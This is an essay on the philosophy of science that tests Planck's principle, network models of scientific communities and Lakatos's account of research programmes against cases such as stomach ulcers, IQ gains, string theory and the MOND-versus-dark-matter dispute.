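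In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Planck's claim on British scientists' reactions to Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. According to the journal Hektoen International, they followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869 and found that age had no influence on who accepted that species evolve. Other summaries say that age made a small difference. The study leaves out scientists who never wrote on the subject, but its findings give Planck little support. Hektoen International also cites a study in which older geologists accepted plate tectonics earlier than younger ones. One possible reason is that established geologists risked less by backing a theory that might fail.

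Deaths and retirements are also too slow to explain much of a rapid change in opinion. If careers last 40 years, about one specialist in 40 leaves a field each year. Most geologists who knew the evidence for sea-floor spreading changed their minds within about a year, too quickly for turnover to account for much of the shift. If acceptance of a theory rises from 5% to 75% in ten years, a quarter of the field's members leave in that time. Even if all of them were opponents and all their replacements supporters, acceptance would reach only 30%, so the other 45 points must come from people who changed their minds. Planck's claim is more plausible for a slow change such as the Copernican one, which took several generations.

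A scientist's earlier work might matter more than age. Stewart (1990) used statistics to study who accepted continental drift. Such statistics are hard to interpret, because a geologist who has argued for fixed continents for years has a reputation to protect but also knows more of the objections to drift. As Planck would have expected, Le Pichon, who changed his mind and accepted drift, was thirty years younger than Ewing, who never did. But Hess, who also accepted it, was only twelve days younger than Ewing.

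### After a leading scientist dies

Planck had complained about authority as well as age. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested the effect of authority in biomedical research. They note that the earlier studies had found little sign that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary ideas. They expected status to matter more in ordinary research, where no overwhelming new evidence forces scientists to change their minds.

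"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" studies 452 eminent American life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. For each paper that one of these stars published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, the study uses the PubMed database to find other papers with similar content. It treats each cluster as a small subfield, which gives 3,076 subfields that lost a star.

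They compared these with 31,142 subfields around stars who had not died. To choose the comparison subfields, they matched papers from the same journal and year, with similar numbers of citations and authors, by stars of similar age. One match for a 1998 yeast paper by Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, was a hepatitis C paper by Alan Perelson. They needed the comparison because small subfields fade even when no star dies. If papers fall by 10% after a star dies but by 15% in the comparison subfields, the death is associated with a relative rise of about 6% (0.90/0.85 = 1.06).

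| Papers in the subfield | Change after the star's death, relative to the comparison subfields |
|---|---|
| By anyone | 5% more (possibly chance) |
| By the star's former co-authors | 21% fewer |
| By everyone else | 9% more |
| By everyone else, among the 1% most cited | 38% more |
| By everyone else, among the least cited quarter | 3% fewer (possibly chance) |

The star's co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, so a large fall in their output and a modest rise in everyone else's roughly cancel out. Most of the additional papers came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, not from the star's established competitors. These newcomers worked on the subfield's usual questions but mostly cited research from outside it.

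The stars had hardly ever blocked anyone directly. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on grant review panels, and three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders did not want to challenge a famous scientist in that scientist's own field. In line with this, newcomers' output of papers rose by about 13% after the deaths of more cited stars and by about 4% after the deaths of less cited ones.

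The paper ends by giving some credence to Planck's remark, but the evidence supports a weaker claim than his. Azoulay and colleagues counted papers, and the newcomers who wrote them may have agreed with the star. When they checked whether later researchers cited the newcomers instead of the older work, they found no sign of a radical break. Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, and the deaths of older stars made little difference. If fields were waiting for an old guard to go, one would expect those later deaths to matter more. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so they must have taken effort away from other subjects. The study is good evidence that status affects which ideas scientists pursue, at least in the life sciences, but it does not measure which ideas they accept.

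### Can scientists talk to each other too much?

A minority view can also disappear because everyone hears the same bad news about it. The philosopher Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, studied this with a model that he took from two economists. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain it with doctors who have an old drug, A, which works for half of all patients, and a new drug, B. B is either slightly better or slightly worse than A, and the doctors don't know which. In each round:

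1. Each doctor has a probability that B is better, which at the start is random.
2. If it is above 0.5, she gives B to all her patients. If it is below 0.5, she gives them A.
3. She sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with.
4. She changes her probability by Bayes' rule.

The doctors can get stuck on A but not on B. If they all use B and it is worse, they will eventually see this in their results. But if they all use A, they learn nothing more about B, so they will never discover that it was better.

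Suppose B works for 51% of patients. Ten doctors know only that the rate is either 51% or 49%, and each starts with a probability of 0.6 that it is 51%. Each gives B to 100 patients. If they share all their data, they all see the same 1,000 results. If 494 or fewer are successes, each doctor's probability falls to 0.48 or lower, and all ten abandon B for good. The chance of this is about 16%.

If the same doctors are instead arranged in a ring, each sees only her own results and those of the two colleagues next to her. A doctor will abandon B if she sees 144 or fewer successes among 300 patients. The chance of that is also about 16%, but because doctors on opposite sides of the ring see different patients, the chance that all ten give up B at once is under 3%. If even one keeps using B, her neighbours continue to see new results for it and may return to it.

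In Zollman's simulations, groups of doctors with fewer links between them found the better treatment more often but took longer. He later found that stubbornness has a similar effect, since doctors with very strong initial opinions also keep testing the better treatment after a run of bad luck. But when he combined strong opinions with few links, the doctors often failed to agree within 10,000 rounds.

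Rosenstock and colleagues repeated the simulations with a much wider range of settings. With ten doctors, 1,000 patients each per round, and a success rate of 51% for B, the ring reached the right answer more often than the fully connected group, but by less than two percentage points. When B's success rate was 52.5% or higher, there was no difference. In groups of 100, with B at only 50.1%, the ring was right every time and the connected group 99.1% of the time, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds and the connected group took 20. Having fewer links therefore gives a large advantage only when the group is small, the options are nearly equal and each batch of data is small.

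They also doubt that withholding good data is the best remedy. A field with little evidence can instead require more before deciding, or keep some members working on each option. This seems right, though no one knows which settings resemble a real science. Zollman (2025) points out that an experimenter could rearrange contacts among five or ten people in a laboratory, but could hardly do so among thousands.

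The doctors in this model disagree only about a number, while Priestley and Lavoisier disagreed about what burning is. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated a simplified version of that dispute. Each of their sixteen agents considered both theories and gave each a degree of support. Half observed how much gas a burning substance takes up, and half how its weight changes. Only the weight change directly distinguishes the two theories.

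When the agents told each other only what each theory predicts, the first half came to favour phlogiston and the second half oxygen. When they also told each other which theory they favoured, they all came to favour oxygen. Specialists on continental drift split in a similar way around 1960, when many in Britain relied on the magnetism of rocks and many in America on gravity surveys. The simulation shows only that people can split like this while still talking to each other. Sharing preferences helped because the better-informed agents were right. If they had been wrong, it could presumably have spread their mistake just as well.

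### Stomach ulcers

Philosophers who wanted a real example of a well-informed community going wrong usually chose stomach ulcers. In 1875 two bacteriologists suggested that bacteria cause ulcers, while others blamed stomach acid. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, reported that he had examined stomach tissue from 1,180 people and found no bacteria living there, but his stain does not show the relevant bacterium well. On the usual account, specialists found his study convincing and dropped the bacterial idea for decades, as Zollman's doctors drop B after a run of bad results. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, treated ulcers with antibiotics from 1958, but he could not get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him.

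Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953 to see what specialists were writing before Palmer. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail, while 145 contained the word "acid" or a related word. So specialists had largely abandoned the bacterial idea before 1954, and Palmer can't have caused them to abandon it.

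The sample covers only one language and one database, but the earlier history makes the result believable. Edward Rosenow, the best-known supporter of the bacterial idea, had looked for the source of infection in the teeth and tonsils, and others could not repeat his experiments. Surgeons had found that cutting the nerve that controls stomach acid relieved ulcers. Many doctors also blamed stress and personality, especially when ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War. Radomski and colleagues add that more people might notice a mistake if it is widely read. Palmer cited a paper by two researchers who had already warned that this stain was unsuitable.

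They think it may be hard to find another historical case in which wide communication did this kind of damage. The mechanism remains possible, but without an example there is little reason to advise scientists to talk to each other less.

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, saw spiral bacteria in stomach tissue. He and Barry Marshall, then a trainee physician, proposed that the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, causes ulcers. Most specialists did not believe them. Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and developed an inflamed stomach, though not an ulcer.

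The specialists had reasons for their doubts. Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy* reports that treatments that reduce acid succeeded more than 90% of the time, compared with about 30% for a placebo. But the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped the treatment. If bacteria were the cause, killing them should keep the ulcers from returning, a result the acid theory gave no reason to expect. In a trial published in 1993, ulcers returned within a year in 8% of the patients given antibiotics and 86% of those given a placebo instead. In 1994 an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics, and Marshall and Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

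This fits Lakatos's account well, because the bacterial programme predicted a lasting cure and the trials confirmed it. The change took little more than a decade, so most of the specialists who accepted it must have changed their minds. His account does less to explain the decades before 1979, when the idea made no progress because almost nobody was working on it.

### How many people should back the less likely theory?

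Lakatos wanted scientists to shelter a young programme for a while, but he did not say how many of them should work on it. Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that a community can benefit when some of its members work on the theory they all consider less likely.

Suppose that ten scientists agree that one theory has a probability of 0.8 and its only rival 0.2. If n of them work on the true theory, the chance that they establish it is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, so one person has a chance of 0.5, two have 0.75, and so on. The chance that the community finds the truth depends on how the ten divide up:

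| Working on the likelier theory | Working on its rival | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 79.9% |
| 9 | 1 | 89.8% |
| 8 | 2 | 94.7% |
| 6 | 4 | 97.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 96.9% |

The tenth person adds almost nothing to the larger group, while one person working on the rival theory adds ten percentage points. But if each scientist only wants to work on the theory that is probably true, all ten will choose the first.

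Kitcher suggested that ambition can help divide researchers between rival theories. If the successful group shares the credit equally, each of ten people working on the likelier theory can expect about 0.8/10, or 0.08, of it. Someone who moves to the rival theory can expect 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.10, so one person should move. A second could then expect only 0.2 × 0.75/2, or 0.075, and should stay. In this example, the wish for credit leads to a nine-to-one split, which is much better than no split but not the best possible. The example also gives a reason to worry about Azoulay and colleagues' findings, since a famous opponent may put off the people who would gain most by moving.

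Kitcher assumes that everybody knows the probabilities and recognises success. Zollman's doctors can do neither, and may abandon the better option because nobody is testing it. For them, a minority is valuable mainly because it keeps producing evidence. Smaldino and colleagues (2023) argue that this holds across several kinds of model, and that anything that preserves a variety of solutions for longer improves the group's final choice. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, find that having fewer contacts is only one of several ways to avoid settling too early, after comparing it with group size, the strength of initial beliefs, ways of learning and weak ties.

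In Gabriel and O'Connor's *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?* (2024), simulated agents tend to ignore evidence against what they already believe. This looks like a fault in an individual, but a moderate tendency often helps the group, while a strong one can leave it permanently divided. A few people as stubborn as Ewing might therefore help a field that would otherwise decide too quickly, but a field full of them might never agree. In another simulation study, *Challenging the Consensus*, like-minded minorities who mostly work with each other do not shift the majority's view if their answers are worse, though on average the whole group takes longer to agree.

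These results support both Lakatos's advice to shelter young programmes and Feyerabend's complaint that the advice has no time limit. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, stress that whatever keeps scientists working on rival theories can also delay agreement on a good one. In medicine, patients would wait longer for an effective treatment.

Lakatos also wrote that scientists tend to join the progressive programme, which sounds like a sensible way to end the period of shelter. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) tested a similar habit in 2,301 simulations. Their simulated scientists collected data, built theories as small neural networks, and copied parts of one another's. When they strongly preferred to copy the theories that seemed most successful, they discarded bad theories efficiently but explored fewer possibilities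 and missed better theories. They also overestimated how good their theories were, especially when the problem was complex.

However, these scientists judged a theory by how well it fitted the data they had used to build it, which Worrall's rule against using the same fact twice forbids. Louis and Dubova, who could see the whole simulated world, measured each theory's real quality on fresh data. Scientists who insisted on successful new predictions before joining a programme would be using a measure much closer to Louis and Dubova's, so they should be harder to mislead. Hiring and promotion committees increasingly use citation counts instead, which do not directly measure a theory's fit to any data.

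## Can the account tell in advance which minority idea deserves support?

Scientists who wait for confirmed predictions before joining a programme should make fewer mistakes, but somebody has to work on it before any are confirmed. These early researchers and their funders must decide whether to support the programme while its record is still short. Paul Feyerabend, an Austrian philosopher and close friend of Lakatos, argued that Lakatos had nothing useful to tell them.

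### Feyerabend's dilemma

The two friends planned a book in which Feyerabend would attack rationalism and Lakatos would defend it. Lakatos died before writing his half. Feyerabend published his own half as *Against Method* (1975) and dedicated it to Lakatos, whom he called a "fellow-anarchist".

His case against Lakatos is a dilemma. If scientists must drop a programme once it degenerates, they will abandon some that would have recovered, such as the kinetic theory of heat, which physicists had some reason to give up in the 1890s. If they may keep a degenerating programme for as long as they like, the rule forbids nothing, and Lakatos can only praise or blame choices that he allows everyone to make.

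A time limit would not help. Wegener proposed continental drift in 1912, and the magnetic records that convinced most geologists came 54 years later, in 1966. Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet near Mercury in 1859, and Einstein made it unnecessary 56 years later, in 1915. A 55-year limit would have kept continental drift and rejected the planet, but nobody could have known in advance to choose that limit.

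Lakatos answered that he was appraising programmes, not advising scientists. He thought people may persist with a degenerating programme if they admit its failures, and he wanted the scores of the rival sides "recorded and publicly displayed at all times". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this position to a state whose police can call people criminals but can never arrest anyone.

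In his 1971 paper on the history of science, however, Lakatos added that people could mostly do this only in private. He wrote that journal editors should refuse their papers and research foundations should refuse them money. That is advice, though to editors and funders rather than scientists, and it brings back the danger of ending programmes that would have recovered. The danger is greater now than it was for Prout's defenders. Marignac could weigh chemicals in his own laboratory, but a physicist with an unusual idea about gravity may need a space telescope to test it.

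Feyerabend sent Lakatos drafts of this argument during the last six years of Lakatos's life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos's surviving letters contain cheerful threats but no answer. In one, he promised to take Feyerabend apart into pieces so small that only an electron microscope could find them.

Alan Musgrave tried to answer this in 1976 by directing the advice at communities rather than individuals. A scientific community should put most of its effort into progressive programmes, while any one member remains free to work on something else. Under this rule, a field makes a mistake if nearly everyone in it works on a degenerating programme and almost nobody on its progressing rival, even if no single member is making one. The rule also fits the calculations showing that a community gains when a few people work on the less likely theory. But it doesn't help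 a funder who has money for one unpopular programme and ten to choose from. Musgrave co-wrote the encyclopedia's entry on Lakatos, and its 2026 revision still calls the matter "very much, an open problem".

But the dilemma proves less than Feyerabend thought. He assumed that a rule is no good if it ever ends a programme that would have recovered, and no practical rule could pass that test. Suppose that 2 of every 100 programmes that have gone twenty years without a confirmed new prediction later recover, and that 20 of every 100 with a recent success go on to have more. A funder who supports only programmes with recent successes will miss the few that recover, but each programme she funds is ten times as likely to succeed as a stalled one. Whether this is a good policy depends on the real figures, which nobody has, partly because philosophers have mostly studied programmes that succeeded.

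### A forecast about intelligence tests

In 1974 Peter Urbach, encouraged by Lakatos and working with him, applied Lakatos's test to an ongoing dispute. Psychologists disagreed about why some groups, such as black and white Americans, had different average scores on intelligence tests. Hereditarians attributed much of the difference to genes. Environmentalists attributed it to schooling, poverty, discrimination and other circumstances. Urbach judged that the environmental programme was degenerating compared with its rival.

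Thirteen years later James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, published evidence from fourteen countries that average IQ scores had risen greatly within a generation. Young Dutch men the army tested in 1982 scored about 20 points higher than those it tested in 1952. A population's genes can't change that much in thirty years, so the cause must be mainly environmental, including schooling, health and familiarity with tests.

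The gains undermined an important hereditarian argument. Test makers set the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15 points. Suppose that genetic differences account for 80% of the variance within each group, which leaves 20% for the environment. The standard deviation due to the environment is then

15 × √0.2 ≈ 6.7 points.

Even if genes explain most of the differences within each group, the environment can still produce a large difference between groups. To explain a gap of 15 points between two groups, their average environments would have to be 15/6.7, or about 2.2, standard deviations apart. The average member of the lower-scoring group would then have a worse environment than about 99% of the other group. That seems hard to believe, but by the same reasoning, the 20-point Dutch gain, which did happen, required an even larger difference of 3 standard deviations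 between one generation and the next.

The gains do not show what causes any particular gap between groups living at the same time, because whatever raised Dutch scores need not be what separates two groups in one country. Flynn doubted that the young men of 1982 were so much more intelligent than their fathers, and thought the tests measured something only weakly linked to intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the gains "spectacularly vindicated" the environmental programme, which is a little too strong. The gains removed a reason to think that an environmental explanation could not work, and they give no support to a genetic one.

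Lakatos always allowed that a degenerating programme could come back, so Urbach's mistake does not contradict him, but it does show the risk of using his test to decide whom to fund. Some of the evidence already existed in 1974. In 1948 the psychologist Read Tuddenham had reported that American soldiers in the Second World War did much better on an intelligence test than soldiers in the First, but neither side had built its case around this fact. An appraisal can go wrong when the judge considers only the facts the rivals are arguing about.

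### Programmes that nobody can test

Lakatos had no category for a programme that makes no empirical progress because nobody can carry out the necessary experiments. Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, proposes to call such a programme stagnant, and means this as a neutral description. A programme is stagnant if it meets four criteria:

1. Pure theorising. It has gone so long without a confirmed prediction that people in the field regard this as a problem.
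2. Singularity. No rival programme is making empirical progress on the same questions.
3. Benign epistemic limits. The obstacles are outside the programme, such as the cost of experiments or the limits of technology, and do not come from false predictions or a badly posed problem.
4. Scientific value. The questions matter enough that many researchers go on working on them.

His examples come from fundamental physics. Today's particle accelerators reach energies of about 10⁴ gigaelectronvolts, and a planned successor might reach 10⁵ in about forty years. Physicists expect the effects of quantum gravity, which would combine quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravitation, to become strong at about 10¹⁹. No machine that anyone can imagine building would reach such energies.

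String theory is the best-known attempt at a theory of quantum gravity. Physicists proposed it around 1970 to explain the force that holds atomic nuclei together. Most of them abandoned it when a better theory of that force appeared. A few noticed that strings could vibrate in a way that matches the particle expected to carry gravity, and kept working on it. Their theory required ten dimensions, so they supposed that six are curled up too small to see. In 1984 Michael Green and John Schwarz removed a serious technical objection, and string theory soon became the largest programme in the field.

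Johansson and Matsubara (2009), in *String Theory and General Methodology; a Reciprocal Evaluation*, describe string theory in Lakatos's terms. Its hard core is that the basic objects in nature are extended things such as strings instead of points, that quantum mechanics holds, and that a symmetry links the particles of matter with those that carry forces. The claim that the extra dimensions are small belongs to the protective belt. String theorists hoped to derive the constants of nature, such as the strength of each force, but found that the theory allows an enormous number of sets of values. Some then proposed that there are many universes, each with its own set, and that we live in one that allows life.

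Johansson and Matsubara conclude that string theory is degenerating by Lakatos's criterion, because physicists knew the constants in advance and the failure to derive them drove the theory's development. They do not advise anyone to leave it, since Lakatos's rule is to replace a degenerating programme with a progressing one, and no progressing one exists. They also see nothing irrational in choosing a riskier programme, since no one has shown that scientists should minimise risk.

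Branahl would call the same programme stagnant. A physicist who thinks her field is degenerating will probably leave it eventually, but one who thinks it is stagnant can stay without embarrassment. Branahl doesn't say how long a programme takes to stagnate, and accepts that "Feyerabend wins" whatever figure he names. He relies instead on each discipline's rough sense of how long is too long.

The criteria are hard to apply. The third requires a judgement that the approach is sound and only the experiments are lacking, which critics of string theory dispute. The fourth is a bigger problem for minority ideas, because Branahl counts financial support and the number of active researchers as signs of scientific value. Three people working on an untestable idea would fail this criterion because there are only three of them, although Lakatos insisted that a theory's worth does not depend on how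 many people believe it. In practice, the category would mostly protect programmes that are already large.

String theory also went from a minority interest in the 1970s to the leading approach by the late 1980s without the confirmed new predictions that are supposed to make programmes grow. One can defend this as a choice about what to pursue, since few physicists say that the evidence has established the theory. But its first supporters must have judged its promise by something other than the record Lakatos wanted to display, probably its mathematical consistency and the lack of a good alternative.

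### Dark matter or a different law of gravity?

The dispute over dark matter is a better test, because both sides make predictions and a small minority opposes a strong consensus. Stars and gas far from the centre of a galaxy move much faster than Newton's law predicts from the visible matter alone. Astronomers had seen similar discrepancies in the orbit of Uranus, where the cause was an unseen planet, and in the orbit of Mercury, where Newton's law was not quite right.

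Most astronomers explain fast-moving stars the way Le Verrier explained Uranus. The hard core of their programme is that Einstein's theory of gravity is correct and that about 85% of all matter is dark matter, which gives off no light. Inside galaxies, Einstein's theory gives nearly the same results as Newton's. The belt includes hypotheses about what dark matter consists of, how it gathers into "halos" around galaxies, and how exploding stars push gas around.

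In 1983 the Israeli physicist Mordehai Milgrom proposed changing the law instead. His theory, modified Newtonian dynamics or MOND, has as its central claim that Newton's law fails when accelerations are far below a constant, a₀, of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. An object that started from rest and accelerated at this rate for a thousand years would reach the speed of a jogger. Well below a₀, the acceleration is

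g = √(gₙ × a₀),

where gₙ is the acceleration that Newton's law gives.

For a star in a circular orbit at distance r from the centre of a galaxy of mass M, gₙ is GM/r² and the acceleration is v²/r. The distance cancels out, which leaves

v⁴ = G × M × a₀.

The speed therefore stays the same however far out the star is. In a galaxy whose stars and gas have the mass of 60 billion suns, Newton's law gives a speed of about 90 kilometres per second at 100,000 light-years from the centre, and MOND gives about 180. At four times that distance, Newton's law gives about 45, while MOND still gives about 180.

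Milgrom designed MOND to give constant rotation speeds, so they can't count as a success if a fact used to build a theory can't also support it. MOND's other consequences are more impressive. A galaxy with 16 times the mass should rotate twice as fast, whatever its size or shape. Astronomers already knew in 1983 that brighter galaxies rotate faster, but Milgrom's equation makes the relation exact and includes gas as well as stars. Later measurements of galaxies that are mostly gas fitted it. Duerr and Wolf (2023), in *Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate*, describe another consequence, that every bump in a galaxy's distribution of light should have a matching bump in its rotation speeds. Galaxies do follow this rule, which is surprising if invisible matter controls the speeds.

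Milgrom also predicted that galaxies whose stars are thinly spread would depart from Newton's law the most, because accelerations in them are low everywhere. In the 1990s the American astronomer Stacy McGaugh, who had assumed that dark matter existed, found that they do. He became one of MOND's best-known supporters, much as Le Pichon had changed sides after seeing the magnetic profile. But few other astronomers followed him.

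### Clusters and the early universe

MOND has serious trouble outside single galaxies. Combes (2026), in *Modified Newtonian Dynamics and galaxy clusters*, examined 106 galaxy clusters and found that they need 4 to 10 times less mass under MOND than under Newton's law, but still more than astronomers can see. She investigates whether the rest is ordinary matter that does not shine, such as dead stars or dense clouds of cold gas. If so, MOND's supporters would still need unseen matter, though not a new kind. The proposal would not be ad hoc in Lakatos's sense if astronomers can work out where to look for the gas.

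The early universe is a harder problem. The cosmic microwave background is faint radiation left over from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. Its temperature varies slightly across the sky, and the variations are strongest at certain sizes, which appear as peaks on a graph. In 1999 McGaugh calculated that in a universe without dark matter the second peak would be unusually low compared with the first, and in 2000 a balloon experiment found that it was. Supporters of dark matter then raised their estimate of the amount of ordinary matter to fit this result. A few years later, other instruments found that the third peak was about as high as the second, as the dark matter theory implies, and higher than McGaugh's calculation allowed.

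A follower of Lakatos who judged by these peaks in 2001 would have put MOND ahead, but five years later she would have had to reverse her verdict. Surveys confirmed another of the cosmologists' predictions in 2005, when they found that galaxies are slightly more likely than chance to lie about 500 million light-years apart, a trace of the same process that made the peaks.

To compete here, MOND's supporters needed a version consistent with Einstein's theory of relativity. Milgrom's equation was not consistent with it, and Jacob Bekenstein's relativistic version, TeVeS, did not appear until 2004. Evidence from cosmology later refuted TeVeS. So did an observation in 2017, when gravitational waves and light from the same collision of two neutron stars arrived within two seconds of each other after travelling for about 130 million years. Under TeVeS, they should have arrived further apart. A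 successor that Constantinos Skordis and Tom Złośnik published in 2021 fits the microwave background because it contains an extra field that behaves like dark matter in the early universe.

| Evidence | Dark matter | MOND |
|---|---|---|
| Stars far out in galaxies move fast | fits, with a suitable halo for each galaxy | built into the theory |
| Rotation speed depends on visible mass in a fixed way | no agreed explanation | follows from the theory |
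| Thinly spread galaxies depart most from Newton's law | explained afterwards | predicted |
| Motions in galaxy clusters | fits | still needs unseen matter |
| Third peak in the microwave background | predicted | fits only the newest version |
| Searches for dark matter particles | none found | none expected |

Supporters of dark matter expect detailed simulations of how galaxies form to explain the second and third rows. McGaugh thinks they won't. In *Why the search for particle dark matter is really hopeless, part 2* (Triton Station, 2026), he calls this hope "an unobtainable chimera" and says no dark matter model yet explains the pattern naturally. Dark matter simulations also failed to match real galaxies in the 1990s, when they produced denser galactic centres and many more small satellite galaxies than astronomers saw.

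### Two verdicts from one test

David Merritt, an American astrophysicist, applied Lakatos's test to this dispute in a 2020 book. He judged that the standard cosmological model is degenerating and that MOND has been progressive, and concluded that scientists should give up the first for the second. Duerr and Wolf apply the same test and reach nearly the opposite verdict, although they accept that MOND predicts the behaviour of galaxies better than its rival does. They have three objections to Merritt:

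1. It is not clear that MOND is a research programme. Its various relativistic versions share little except that they reduce to Milgrom's equation for weak gravity, so it is hard to say what the hard core is.
2. It has almost no positive heuristic. Milgrom's equation gives no plan for building the next theory, and theorists arrived at the relativistic versions by trial and error.
3. The series of theories is not progressive. MOND's successes come from Milgrom's original work, and none of the relativistic versions has predicted a new fact that observers then confirmed, as Merritt himself accepts.

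The third objection is the strongest, because Lakatos's conditions compare each version of a theory with the one before. Newton's successors found Neptune, whereas theorists developing MOND have mostly tried to avoid refutation. But the objection concerns how well they have developed the idea, which could still be right. Prout's followers had no plan that led to isotopes either.

Duerr and Wolf also test the common complaint that MOND is ad hoc. They use Samuel Schindler's account, on which a hypothesis is ad hoc if neither the theory it protects nor accepted background knowledge gives any good reason to believe it. By this measure, both sides make some ad hoc assumptions, but MOND makes more because it fits poorly with relativity. They warn that whether a hypothesis is ad hoc is not a sure guide to whether it is true. Wolfgang Pauli's proposal of the neutrino was ad hoc when he made it,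 but the particle exists. It was natural for Newtonians to propose the planet Vulcan, which turned out not to exist.

The same test gives two verdicts because Merritt gives most weight to predictions about galaxies, while Duerr and Wolf require a theory to cover cosmology as well. Lakatos never said how to weigh a surprising success in one area against a failure in another. He did say that a new programme must explain what the old one successfully explained before replacing it. MOND does not do this for galaxy clusters, so on the present evidence astronomers are right to accept dark matter. They would be wrong to conclude that nobody should work on MOND, because the regularities in galaxies need an explanation whichever side is right. Duerr and Wolf think it perfectly reasonable for MOND's supporters to ask for a grace period, and note that other researchers already discuss the supporters'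 work at least as much as that of other small groups.

Their last complaint, which applies beyond MOND, is that Lakatos gave no forward-looking advice. They point out that his judgements need so much hindsight that he could not have passed a final one on MOND. Merritt therefore could not use Lakatos's method, as he had hoped, to give astronomers a reason to change sides now.

### Stars that orbit far apart

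In 2025 and 2026, researchers argued most about a test that uses widely separated pairs of orbiting stars instead of galaxies. The pull of a star like the sun falls to a₀ at about 7,000 times the Earth–sun distance, so Newton's law and MOND should give different predictions for wider pairs. As *High-Precision Differential Radial Velocities of C3PO Wide Binaries* (2025) points out, this test does not depend on assumptions about dark matter, which is too thinly spread to affect two neighbouring stars.

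MOND's supporters expect only part of the effect here, because in MOND the pull of the whole Milky Way partly restores Newton's law. They predict that gravity between such stars is about 1.4 times as strong as under Newton's law, which raises their speeds by a factor of √1.4, or about 18%. Two stars of the sun's mass, 10,000 times as far apart as the Earth and sun, would move relative to each other at about 420 metres per second under Newton's law and about 500 under MOND.

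The Gaia space telescope has measured the positions and motions of more than a billion stars. Using its third data release, the astronomer Kyu-Hyun Chae calculated a factor of 1.43 ± 0.06, close to MOND's prediction. Indranil Banik, who had worked on MOND for years, and his colleagues found no departure from Newton's law. Both analyses started from the same catalogue of star pairs.

The results depend heavily on which pairs a researcher keeps. If one of the two stars has a hidden companion, it also moves around that companion, so the pair looks too fast. Two stars passing each other by chance can also look like a pair. *A Quality Framework for Testing Gravity with Wide Binaries* (2026) reports that such errors can mimic MOND, and that the speeds fit Newton's law once strict checks remove doubtful pairs. *Distributions of wide binary stars in theory and in Gaia data* (2025), which uses the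 momentum of the orbits instead of their speeds, also finds no sign of MOND.

In July, Chae's side reviewed the critics' objections in *Revisiting Data Quality Control and Multiple-star Modeling in Wide Binary Gravity Tests* (2026) and still found the effect in three different tests. The paper attributes the critics' results to too few pairs or too narrow a range of accelerations. Other researchers have measured the full motion of a few pairs in three dimensions, which requires fewer assumptions. One group did this for 36 pairs and reported a factor of about 1.6 ± 0.2, but *No Gravitational Anomaly in Wide Binaries from Forward Modeling of 3D Orbits* (2026) finds nothing unusual with a similar method. This is Duhem's problem again, because each side can blame the other's assumptions about hidden stars, and some of these assumptions must be wrong.

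In June 2026 Macdonald, in *Astronomers discover a galaxy seemingly devoid of dark matter*, reported a third galaxy that seems to have no dark matter, lying in a line with the other two. Quanta Magazine's *Triplet of ‘Ghostly’ Galaxies Hints at What Dark Matter Is — and Isn’t* (2026) suggests that a collision may have left them without it, and describes this as trouble for alternative theories of gravity. A collision can separate a galaxy's gas from its dark matter, but a modified law of gravity would still apply to the galaxy afterwards. MOND's supporters can answer that the pull of a large neighbouring galaxy weakens the effect MOND predicts, as the Milky Way's pull does for pairs of stars. Whether that is enough to explain these galaxies depends on how far away the neighbour is, which is difficult to measure.

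### Who keeps the score?

Lakatos wanted a public record of each side's successes and failures, but he didn't say who should keep it. So far volunteers have kept it, often with a stake in the result. Urbach was Lakatos's student and collaborator, and Merritt sympathised with MOND. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, applied the test to their own field, which uses artificial neural networks as models of the brain, and judged it "highly progressive". Superdeterminism is the idea that hidden factors dating from the Big Bang fix the instrument settings in quantum experiments. Kitajima (2025), in *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science*, judged it less progressive than its rival but offered no final verdict.

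These judges may all be right. But Lakatos left them a lot to decide, including where a programme begins and ends, which facts are novel, and how much an old failure matters. An enthusiast can make each decision in good faith and still arrive at the answer she started with. Outsiders don't fully solve this problem, because they must rely on specialists to tell them which predictions were difficult. Banik's result carries some extra weight because it went against a theory he had spent years developing.

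Scientists can remove some of this freedom by fixing the rules before they see the data. *Estimator forensics for the wide-binary gravity test* (2026) showed how hidden companions and elongated orbits together can produce a false signal, and set out in detail, ahead of Gaia's fourth release, how to analyse the new measurements. This resembles Popper's demand that scientists say in advance what result would count against them. Lakatos thought this was too much to ask of a whole programme, but scientists can do it for a single prediction. Such a protocol works best if both sides accept it, because otherwise one side can still say that the other chose the wrong pairs of stars.

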